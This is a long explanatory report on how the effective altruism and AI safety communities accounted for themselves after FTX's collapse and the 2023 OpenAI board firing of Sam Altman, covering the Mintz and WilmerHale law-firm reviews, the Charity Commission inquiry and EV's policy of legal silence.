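# How effective altruism and AI safety examined themselves after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

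## Background: two scandals and the accounts that followed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It grew up around a group of philosophers and students in Oxford, who chose its name in 2011, and it became a large early funder of work on the safety of artificial intelligence. Two scandals hit it about a year apart. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a month later US prosecutors charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then EA's best-known donor, with fraud. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Two of the four directors who voted to fire him had ties to EA.

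After both events, people in EA and AI safety tried to explain their own part in them. Some hired law firms, some wrote forum posts, and a few gave long podcast interviews. In this report, an inside account is any account of the community's conduct that the people or organisations concerned wrote or commissioned. Critics have long doubted such accounts because the people behind them have something to lose. A less obvious worry is that journalists and critics may have chosen the questions. If so, answering them may have taken time that the community needed for other questions, or pushed people into asking things they would otherwise have left alone.

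### The movement and the AI safety community

The founding idea of EA is that charities differ enormously in how much good they do with a given sum, so a donor's choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift. Early members mostly gave to global health, funding malaria nets, for example. Others focused on farm animal welfare. From the mid-2010s, a growing share of the money and talent went to reducing risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and AI came to get the most attention among them.

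The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations working to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. It overlaps with EA, but part of it is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, before EA had a name. Many EA donors have no interest in AI, and plenty of safety researchers at universities and AI companies would object to being called effective altruists. The two groups are connected mostly through money and careers. EA funders paid for much of the early safety research, and EA groups steered students towards the field. Members of both also argue in public on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

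Nobody is in charge of effective altruism or AI safety. This shaped what followed, because no person or body had the authority to order an inquiry into "EA" or the duty to answer for it. Each organisation could investigate itself, but nobody was responsible for examining problems that didn't belong to any one organisation.

### The organisations in 2022

Effective Ventures (EV) consisted of two linked charities, EV UK and EV US. By November 2022 it handled contracts and payroll for about a dozen of the movement's projects and was legally responsible for them. It had no chief executive, and two boards of volunteers made the decisions.

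The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences and the EA Forum, was one of EV's projects. EV was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism too, so older documents use that name for the whole organisation. 80,000 Hours, another EV project, gives career advice (the name is roughly the number of working hours in a career) and had for years directed people towards AI safety.

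Most of the money came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but nearly all the accounts of the two scandals use the old name. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Bankman-Fried's foundation, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed more than $130 million, much of it to AI safety and other work on catastrophic risk, which probably made it the second-largest funder in EA.

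The same few people held roles in several of these organisations. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and sat on EV's boards. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had co-founded both EA's first organisations and 80,000 Hours, advised the Future Fund and was a trustee of EV UK. So when FTX collapsed, some of the people best placed to say what had happened had to stay out of EV's decisions about it.

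### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried was involved in EA long before he opened FTX. MacAskill met him in 2012, when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and made the case to him for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He became a trader at the firm Jane Street, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as an example. He worked briefly at CEA in 2017 and served for a time on the board of the charity that became EV US. Later in 2017 he started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with other people from the movement. Many of them quit in 2018 after a dispute over how he ran it. Their departure is the best candidate for a warning that people in EA had and most outside investors lacked. Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019.

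FTX told customers that their deposits were safe, while Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda and spent the money. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, leaving grantees unsure whether they would receive promised money or have to return what they had already spent. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

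A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The OpenAI board fired Altman about two weeks after the verdict, while the community was still reading about the FTX scandal.

Bankman-Fried has lost in court at every stage since. Kaplan rejected his request for a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026), and on 12 June a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. His main argument on appeal was that the judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The argument had some basis. The bankruptcy team later recovered enough, partly by selling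 a stake that FTX had bought in the AI company Anthropic, to promise most customers the full dollar value of their accounts as of November 2022, though those who had held bitcoin missed its later rise. The judges held that this didn't matter because the fraud was complete as soon as he transferred the money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

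Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon a few days before that ruling. On 10 September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review his conviction and the order to forfeit $11 billion, which he calls an unconstitutional fine (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). No decision had been reported by early December.

The criminal case covered what Bankman-Fried did, not what people in EA had known about him or what they should have done with that knowledge. The law firm Mintz, which EV hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, but people there could still have been careless about him.

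### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was unusual in that the board of a nonprofit controlled the company. The directors' duty to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity came before any duty to investors. EA money played a small part in OpenAI's history. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he served until 2021. By November 2023 the board had six members.

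| Director | Position | Part in the firing | Known organisational tie to EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his job and his seat | None |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Took no part; lost the chair | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to remove Altman | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to remove Altman | None |
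| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to remove Altman | Former employee of Open Philanthropy |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to remove Altman | Trustee of EV UK when FTX collapsed |

On Friday 17 November the four announced that they had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman but failed to agree. They then replaced Mira Murati, whom they had named interim chief executive on Friday, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Sutskever also signed, and said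 he regretted his part. Late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the four, D'Angelo.

People disagree about how far OpenAI's crisis was also a crisis for EA. Those who blame the movement point to Toner and McCauley, whose votes were needed for a majority, and to the board's stated purpose, which matched EA worries about AI. But the other two votes came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, who were not from the movement. The directors said they acted because of concerns about honesty. Shear wrote within days that they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and the law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, came to a similar view. There is no public evidence that any EA organisation took part in the decision. EA ideas may still have influenced directors without anyone instructing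 them, but that is much harder to establish than how they voted.

The difference also affected who had to explain themselves. EA charities had taken Bankman-Fried's money and promoted him, and after FTX collapsed they had regulators and creditors to deal with. No EA organisation had any such obligation after the OpenAI firing, so whatever the community wrote about it was voluntary.

### Five kinds of account

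Outside lawyers and public bodies carry out legal and regulatory investigations. The lawyers report to the board that hired them, while public bodies such as the Charity Commission for England and Wales report to the public. Leaders and staff write organisational reviews of their own organisation's conduct, usually for donors, partner organisations and the rest of the community. Prominent individuals give personal accounts on the forums or in interviews, speaking for themselves to members and increasingly to outsiders. Anyone with an account on the EA Forum or LessWrong can join forum discussion there, and participants write mainly for one another. Researchers inside the community survey its members for organisations that want to know their views.

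Among these five, the accounts with more access to evidence tend to be less open. The lawyers could read emails and interview staff, but their reports usually stay with the client because publishing them can forfeit legal privilege. That privilege lets the client keep communications with its lawyers from an opponent. A forum poster can publish anything but has usually seen no documents.

### Terms for judging the accounts

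A postmortem is a review after a failure in which people ask what happened, why, and what should change. Engineers hold one after a website goes down, and often agree beforehand not to punish anyone, so that people will talk. Few of the accounts of FTX or the OpenAI board crisis are full postmortems, and many deal with only one of the three questions.

Hindsight bias, one of two well-studied errors that make postmortems hard, is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), in which he gave people the same short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. A critic who said in December 2022 that FTX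 was plainly a fraud because it was a young crypto firm in the Bahamas made the same error, since professional investors had looked at those facts and put in about $2 billion. Hindsight bias is a defence only for overlooking facts that seemed innocent at the time, so someone who had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018 cannot use it to explain them away.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a risky heart operation. The students rated it higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. It would be outcome bias to call the OpenAI directors' vote a mistake merely because Altman was back by Tuesday. The appeals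 court avoided this bias in its ruling on Bankman-Fried by considering what he did with the money and ignoring whether the bets paid off.

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people consider important, rather than over how they answer them. The classic study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), for which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues voters called most important matched those covered most in the news they followed, with a correlation above 0.9. If EA leaders spent 2023 discussing who knew about the fraud because reporters kept asking, the reporters had set the agenda, even if they disliked every answer. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether the press influenced voters or the reverse, and both may have been reacting to the Vietnam War.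 The same problem arises with EA, so any test of press influence there has to start with who raised a question first.

Framing affects how people understand an event they are already paying attention to. In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is to blame or what to do. "An EA coup at OpenAI" and "a board that stopped trusting its chief executive" can describe the same vote. Someone who accepts the first description will want to keep EAs off boards, which would make little sense as a response to the second.

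Crowding out happens when one question gets less attention because another took the time, money or willingness to answer it. An example would be EV's managers never examining how so many projects had come to depend on one donor because they had spent a year helping lawyers establish who knew of the fraud. Crowding out is hard to prove, because the managers might never have examined that dependence anyway, and because an inquiry into one failure can instead uncover others that nobody was looking for.

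## Legal and regulatory investigations after FTX

Within six weeks of FTX's bankruptcy, EV had hired a law firm to investigate its ties to FTX, the British charity regulator had opened an inquiry into EV UK, and both EV charities were preparing for a claim from FTX's creditors. The investigators had more access than any later writer could get. But the proceedings also gave almost everyone at EV a legal reason to keep quiet, and some of the people who knew most said very little for more than a year.

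### The Mintz investigation

EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate shortly after the collapse. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the New York office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and interviewed dozens of people who knew about EV's dealings with FTX and Alameda. They finished in September 2023. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000, and EV's staff also spent a great deal of time on it.

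Zachary Robinson, who had become interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, announced the result on 13 December. Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, trustees and the leaders of the projects it housed, knew of the fraud. EV has published no other findings from the investigation.

Halperin confirmed on the EA Forum the next day that Robinson's description was accurate. He added that the evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial, held after his team had finished, supported the same conclusion. Three former executives who had pleaded guilty, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

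That testimony is probably better evidence than the Mintz finding, because it is public and the witnesses had no reason to protect EV. A commenter on Will MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) pointed out that cooperating witnesses can expect lighter sentences the more people they help to convict. They would therefore have gained by telling prosecutors about anyone at EV they knew to be in on the fraud.

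So the finding is very likely true but narrow. A trustee who had heard that Bankman-Fried lied to business partners, or who suspected something and chose not to ask, would still not have known that he was taking customers' deposits.

### Why EV wanted it, and who set the questions

In October 2024 Robinson gave three purposes for the investigation, and noted that different people at EV had cared about different ones.

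EV wanted to prepare for legal action. It had taken millions of dollars from FTX, and its leaders didn't know what the bankruptcy estate might sue over or what their own colleagues had done. (The estate collects what a bankrupt company owned or is owed, in order to repay creditors.) To prepare, EV needed to find out whatever the estate's lawyers might find.

EV also wanted to show the Charity Commission that it was being proactive. The Commission views charities more favorably when they look for their own problems, so its expectations shaped what EV asked.

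The investigation's last purpose was to tell EV's own leaders whether anyone had taken part in wrongdoing or done anything else that should affect whether they kept an influential position. While Mintz was still investigating, Nicole Ross, a trustee of EV US, wrote that her board was waiting for the results before deciding whether to remove any member for reasons related to FTX.

EV never announced what it decided. Everyone who sat on either board when FTX collapsed has since left, including Nick Beckstead and MacAskill, the two trustees with roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Robinson attributed the turnover to burnout, an allegation of misconduct against one trustee, disagreements with the boards, and some members' limited ability to contribute while recused from matters involving FTX. He did not cite any conclusion by Mintz. Mintz may have reported nothing that called for a removal,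 or the people concerned may have left before the boards had to decide, but EV has published nothing that would settle the question.

Journalists did not directly set any of these three questions. They were asking who in EA had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, and EV did not publish an answer.

### The argument over how narrow it was

In March 2024 Robinson, by then chief executive of CEA, cited the investigation in a Washington Post op-ed as part of EA's reflection and reform after FTX. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion under Emma_2's *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* (2024), a notice from CEA's communications team. He said people at CEA had told him that they never expected the investigation to help them reflect, and that several thought the restrictions that came with it did harm. He thought its main aim was to clear CEA's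 name, and he objected only to calling that institutional reform.

A few days later Rebecca Kagan, a former board member of EV US, agreed with much of this. She had resigned in 2023 over what the charity described, in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023), as disagreements with the boards' strategy and approach. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she called the investigation narrow and wrote that it had mostly concerned EV's legal exposure. She wanted an external, public inquiry into the community's mistakes over FTX.

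Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had gone further in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), describing the investigation as looking "purely" at legal risk. He corrected himself on 5 April, after speaking to someone who had been involved in the response to FTX. He now believed that Mintz's main goal had been to reduce EV's legal exposure, but that this had led the lawyers to consider a somewhat wider range of topics, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies and matters that touched on broader EA mistakes. He added that it was hard to be sure of any of this because EV had not published the investigation's scope.

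Bensinger's corrected version fits the other evidence best. Ross had described the subject as EV's relationship to FTX, Alameda, Bankman-Fried and related individuals, which is much broader than whether anyone knew of a crime. Robinson's third purpose was also broader than that. Mintz may therefore have looked at far more than EV published, and some critics treated the scope of the published finding as the scope of the investigation. Habryka's phrase "extreme narrowness of the questions investigated" is a fair description of what EV made public, but nobody outside can tell whether it is fair to Mintz.

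There was a better argument over whether commissioning the investigation was itself a reason to trust EV. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had been a trustee of EV UK when the boards hired Mintz, thought it was. He saw the main purpose as giving people justified trust when they might reasonably fear a cover-up. Letting outside lawyers read everyone's messages is much less risky for an honest organisation than for a corrupt one, so inviting them to do so is evidence of honesty.

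A forum user called Jason replied that this works only if a bad result would get out. He guessed that no more than 10 to 15 people at EV had seen the full report, nearly all of them insiders unlikely to leak it, and the lawyers would lose their licences if they talked. An organisation with something to hide could have commissioned the same investigation, kept the report private and published only the sentence that suited it.

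Jason also suggested that EV could have published a list of questions before Mintz began, with a scale of possible answers running from "ruled out with very high confidence" to "almost certain". One of his examples was whether anyone at EV had been negligent or reckless in accepting Bankman-Fried as a donor, judged by the normal standards for vetting in nonprofits. EV could still have withheld an answer, but everyone would have noticed. Cotton-Barratt said that he hadn't thought of this at the time and that it made sense.

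I don't want to be too quick, however, to accept another of Jason's inferences.

He guessed that if Mintz had cleared EV of negligence, EV would have published that too. But Mintz may never have reached a conclusion on negligence, and anyone considering a lawsuit could have attacked a published one. Robinson said EV published nothing more because doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privileges that EV meant to keep. Those reasons would apply whether the rest of the report was flattering or damning.

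### The Charity Commission inquiry

The Charity Commission, unlike Mintz, published its conclusions. On 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy, EV UK filed a serious incident report with the Commission, as charities must when something threatens their money or reputation. EV UK held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. On 2 December the trustees told the Commission that they had excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. It announced the inquiry at the end of January in *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform* (2023), stating that there was no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time.

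Howie Lempel's *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2023), written when Lempel was EV UK's interim chief executive, explained that in a statutory inquiry the Commission could demand documents, require individuals to answer questions and even replace trustees. One reader skimmed the ten oldest case reports on the Commission's website to see what EV UK might expect, and found that four of the charities had closed and that four more cases had ended in action concerning trustees. Another pointed out that many such inquiries start from obvious wrongdoing, so they were a poor guide to this one.

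The Commission set its own questions, from its duties under charity law. It examined three matters:

- how far the charity's assets were at risk
- whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect its property
- how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) was favourable on the first two, finding that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They had ring-fenced the FTX money and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects an organisation that suspects it is about to deal with criminal property.

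The Commission's findings on governance were more mixed. Because Beckstead and MacAskill also had roles at the FTX Foundation, it was not always clear which body they were acting for. EV UK gave trustees and staff no formal training on what counted as a conflict of interest, and until October 2022, a month before the collapse, it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. It did not always follow its financial policies or review them regularly as its income grew. However, the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money or of trustees acting against the charity's interests.

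The inquiry also covered a matter unrelated to FTX. In February 2023 the trustees filed a second report, about a historic safeguarding incident involving a former trustee. The Commission found no wider pattern within the charity, but it thought the revised safeguarding policies could be stronger and gave advice about them.

Robinson later wrote on EV's behalf that it had made none of its reforms because of the Commission's recommendations, and that it had proactively made all those the Commission mentioned. Judging by the published report, he is right about the order of events, since the trustees changed their finance, legal and conflict-of-interest arrangements before the Commission noted the changes. But they made many of these changes while under inquiry by a regulator that they knew would reward initiative, so the Commission may well have influenced the reforms without recommending any.

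Rob Gledhill's *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024), the charity's response, welcomed the findings. One reader took a "slightly less rosy" view, and found it frustrating that a movement built partly on criticising ineffective charities had lacked basic controls at one of its core organisations. Both reactions are reasonable, since EV UK came out well compared with the older cases, but the faults the Commission described were elementary.

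### The settlement with FTX's creditors

The Commission, the only regulator to publish findings on EV, regulates only EV UK, and most of the money had gone to EV US. In November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement under which EV US would pay back more than $22.5 million (Emlyn Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). EV UK returned $4,246,503, about 16% of the $26,786,503 that the two charities together paid the estate. That total equaled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

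Robinson said that the payment came entirely from money that FTX had given or that other donors had knowingly set aside for the payment, so no later donations would go to FTX's creditors. He expected the settlements to permanently resolve matters between EV and the estate. The Commission took no part in the negotiations. The settlements are little evidence of fault, because a bankruptcy estate can pursue gifts even when the recipient took them in good faith, and a charity may prefer to settle rather than fight the claim.

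### How legal risk turned into silence

Meanwhile, EV restricted what its staff and trustees could say in public. Its lawyers repeatedly and strongly advised that public statements carried legal risk. Bankruptcy lawyers trying to recover money could use a candid forum post about what someone should have noticed in 2018 as evidence. Tyler Whitmer's *The relative silence on FTX/SBF* (2022) gave the community a lawyer's view that people should stay quiet for others' sake as well as their own, since litigation is expensive and unpleasant even for a blameless witness.

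EV also didn't know its own position. To say how much FTX money it held, for example, staff had to work out which FTX companies counted, what each of the two EV charities had received, how much the projects had already spent and what FTX had promised but never sent. A wrong public answer might be used against EV later.

EV's projects also shared a legal structure, so a careless statement by someone at CEA could bring a lawsuit whose costs fell on projects with no interest in discussing FTX. EV therefore set its rules to suit the more cautious projects, then loosened them in stages.

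| Period | What needed approval |
|---|---|
| November and December 2022 | All public communication related to FTX |
| From late December 2022 | Slightly less; EV has not described the change in detail |
| From February 2023 | Comments on EV's relationship with FTX or on its legal structure |
| By October 2024 | Comments on details of the FTX settlement and its legal implications, or on EV's legal structure |

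The February change let people discuss FTX in general, but they still needed approval to discuss EV's own relationship with FTX, which EV's people had the most to say about. Some staff were confused or frightened by the rules and kept saying less than they could have.

Legal privilege made it hard even to explain the policy. EV had to work out how privilege applied within each charity, what happened to it when one charity shared advice with the other, and how the two countries' laws interacted. Fewer communications are privileged in the UK than in the US, while lawsuits are more common in the US. By sharing a document between the two countries, EV risked combining the weaker British protection with the greater American chance of a lawsuit in which the other side would seek the document. Some people at EV came to believe that the first advice they received about privilege had been wrong, which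 caused further delay.

MacAskill drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but his personal lawyers firmly opposed his speaking, and his advisers told him that things would be clearer by January. That date kept slipping. By March 2023 he had a post ready and felt able to publish it, but Mintz objected. As MacAskill remembers it, the firm told him that the draft was right on the line where it would consider resigning from the investigation if he posted it. Its lawyers feared that witnesses who read his account might change what they told investigators. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view but could not show MacAskill the legal advice it had received, so he had trouble judging whether staying silent was worth it.

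Mintz's worry was sensible, because MacAskill was a central witness whom many of the others knew and respected. But it delayed his account, which could have told the community much more than the investigation's one published finding. This is the clearest documented example of one form of self-examination hindering another after FTX.

The Mintz investigation caused only part of the delay in MacAskill's public reflections on FTX. In late March 2024 Habryka wrote that the investigation seemed to have kept those reflections out of the public record completely. MacAskill's first podcast interview about FTX came out days later, about 17 months after the collapse. He had waited the first four months on his own lawyers' advice and the next nine for Mintz and then for the bankruptcy settlement. Travel and a podcast host's schedule accounted for the rest.

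### Whether the silence was worth it

Robinson cautiously defended the policy. He thought it plausible that the restrictions had protected people and organisations from undeserved lawsuits. EV's trustees and executives had little legal experience and no time to assess the arguments themselves, so deferring to their lawyers seemed to him a better rule than overruling them without knowing much about the subject.

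Robinson wrote that the policy "seriously worsened community sense-making" and reduced the community's trust in prominent people and institutions. He also thought that EV had made avoidable mistakes. It should have learned how legal privilege worked much sooner, it kept underestimating how long the proceedings would last, and it never properly explained the policy in public. Kagan and Cotton-Barratt had both meant to write about it, but each resigned before doing so. When EV's staff pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found that the advice was broader than it needed to be. Robinson was very unsure whether adopting such a strict policy had been a mistake.

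It is hard to be sure whether EV's policy of silence was worthwhile, because nobody can count the lawsuits it avoided. The best objection to the policy concerns whose risk the lawyers were weighing. Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, explained the restrictions in *Why you're not hearing as much from EA orgs as you'd like* (2022). A reader complained in the comments that "legal risk" meant risk to particular people and organisations, and that those organisations were not the movement. A commenter under MacAskill's post made a similar distinction. Advice to stay silent was almost certainly right for an individual with something to lose, but a lawyer acting for a charity will give too little weight to whether the wider community understands what happened. EV could have accepted more legal risk for that community's sake, but it would have been making that choice on behalf of projects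 and colleagues who might have suffered the consequences.

### Questions outside the lawyers' remit

Lawyers and regulators are good at establishing whether someone knew of a crime or breached a duty, because both questions have legal definitions and can be investigated through documents and interviews. The findings of Mintz and the Commission make it very unlikely that EV's people were accomplices to the fraud or that EV UK's trustees neglected its money after FTX failed.

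Neither was set up to judge how EA had treated Bankman-Fried before that. Trustees owe their legal duties to the charity. In the Charity Commission's press release (2024), its head of investigations, Amy Spiller, said the Commission had wanted to ensure that EV had protected itself against financial or reputational damage. A charity could publicly endorse a fraudster for years and still pass that test if it promptly ring-fenced his donations when he was caught. The Commission had not set out to examine whether EA's praise had made customers or investors more willing to trust FTX.

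Habryka thought it mattered less which donors to accept than why a man driven largely by EA principles had built a company on fraud. He noted that customers would have been harmed just as much if Bankman-Fried had never given CEA a dollar. Jason agreed that this question deserved study, but doubted that EV was a suitable sponsor, given its links to Bankman-Fried. He also saw little chance that FTX's former executives would cooperate while they still had reason to fear prosecution.

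## The law-firm review at OpenAI and the later court record

Like EV, OpenAI hired a law firm after its crisis and published very little of what the lawyers learned. Much more came out later through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, filed against the company in 2024. His lawyers could make the people who fired Altman hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Outsiders can therefore compare what those people said voluntarily about the firing with their testimony.

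### What WilmerHale did and found

The new board assigned the review of the firing to a committee of two directors, former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. They hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that Altman would rejoin the board, and that the directors had full confidence in him. It published only a summary of the review, a few paragraphs long.

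According to that summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing
- the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons
- the decision did not come from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, or from anything the company had told investors, customers or business partners
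- the directors expected to ease management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company
- they acted fast, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond
- they had the discretion to fire him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale's last finding left the directors free to fire Altman or keep him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, drew the stronger conclusion that the board should not have fired him. One forum commenter guessed that the lawyers must have found no lies, because lying to a board would mandate removal. But a board very rarely has a legal duty to dismiss its chief executive, so Altman could have misled the directors quite often without obliging them to fire him.

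WilmerHale's finding about safety was about the directors' motives. The firm did not conclude that OpenAI's products were safe or that the directors had no worries about them. Taylor and Summers later went further, writing in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

OpenAI did not explain why the directors had stopped trusting Altman, as Gerut noticed, or whether they were right to.

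### How wide the review was

OpenAI said the review covered the events around the removals of 17 November. It added that WilmerHale had looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others the lawyers identified themselves, so the investigation may have been fairly broad. The published findings, however, cover only why the directors fired Altman, how they did it and whether they were allowed to. OpenAI published nothing on whether the complaints about him were true, or on whether a nonprofit board could still control the company. Limited publication also made the Mintz investigation hard for outsiders to assess.

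*An OA update*, a LessWrong post written just before the summary came out, predicted that the review would exonerate Altman and said its scope had probably been too narrow from the beginning. The post based this on a leak of damaging material about Altman. It argued that Taylor and Summers could put whatever they liked in their own report, so the leak probably came from people who had no control over the report and expected it to favor Altman. The prediction was correct, but the argument shows only that Altman's opponents expected to lose, which they could also have expected from a fair review.

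After OpenAI published the summary, critics on LessWrong complained that "dozens" of interviews would barely cover the people directly involved in the firing, let alone Altman's outside business dealings or complaints about Brockman. They also noted that OpenAI was setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline but had not mentioned offering witnesses similar protection during the review. A lack of protection would be a serious fault if employees feared for their jobs, but the omission is weak evidence of one, since the lawyers could have promised confidentiality without OpenAI mentioning it in a short summary.

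*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 forum post, defended the review. It argued that companies typically keep internal investigations private, and that law firms usually report facts and legal conclusions and leave the client to judge whether someone behaved well enough to keep a job. It also argued that the new directors would have fired Altman themselves if WilmerHale had found something egregious.

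That last point depends on how free the new directors were to fire Altman. Most employees had threatened to leave over the first firing, so a director could have doubted his honesty and still thought that firing him again would be worse for the company than keeping him.

The evidence on the committee's independence is mixed. Taylor and Summers wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. But according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman's conditions for returning included vetting a new board, with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Both may be right, since the two sides were negotiating. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still a director in March 2024,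 and Taylor said the conclusion that Altman was the right leader was unanimous.

### What the departed directors said in 2024

For six months after leaving the board, Toner and McCauley said little in public. In late May 2024 they argued in The Economist that governments must regulate AI companies, because a company's own governance will not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to support WilmerHale's conclusion and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. A written report may never have existed, since OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings for the committee but no written document.

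Toner gave details that same week on a podcast, the TED AI Show. In the passage transcribed in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, an EA Forum post, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave four examples:

- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
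- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.
- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.
- After she published a research paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

She also said, as Gizmodo reported, that two executives had come to the board that October with screenshots of Altman's lying and manipulation.

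| What WilmerHale found, according to OpenAI | What Toner said | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust led to the firing | All four directors had stopped believing Altman | They agree on the cause, but only Toner says whose fault it was |
| The statement of 17 November gave the board's reasons accurately | Altman was not honest with the board | They agree on the reasons; OpenAI does not say whether the accusation was true |
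| Worries about product safety did not cause the decision | Altman misinformed the board about safety processes | They conflict, at least in part |
| OpenAI's finances did not cause the decision | Altman hid his ownership of the Startup Fund | Different questions: the company's finances and Altman's own interests |
| The board gave Altman no chance to respond | He had an innocuous explanation for every incident | No conflict; Toner's claim may explain why the board did not ask him |
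| His conduct "did not mandate removal" | A board cannot oversee a chief executive it does not believe | Different questions: whether the board had to fire him and whether it had good reason to |

Overseeing safety was a large part of the directors' job, so if they fired Altman partly because they could not find out whether the safety processes worked, safety was among their reasons. This would be true even if, as OpenAI could reply, they objected to his dishonesty regardless of its subject. The review's finding is correct only if "product safety" means danger from a particular product.

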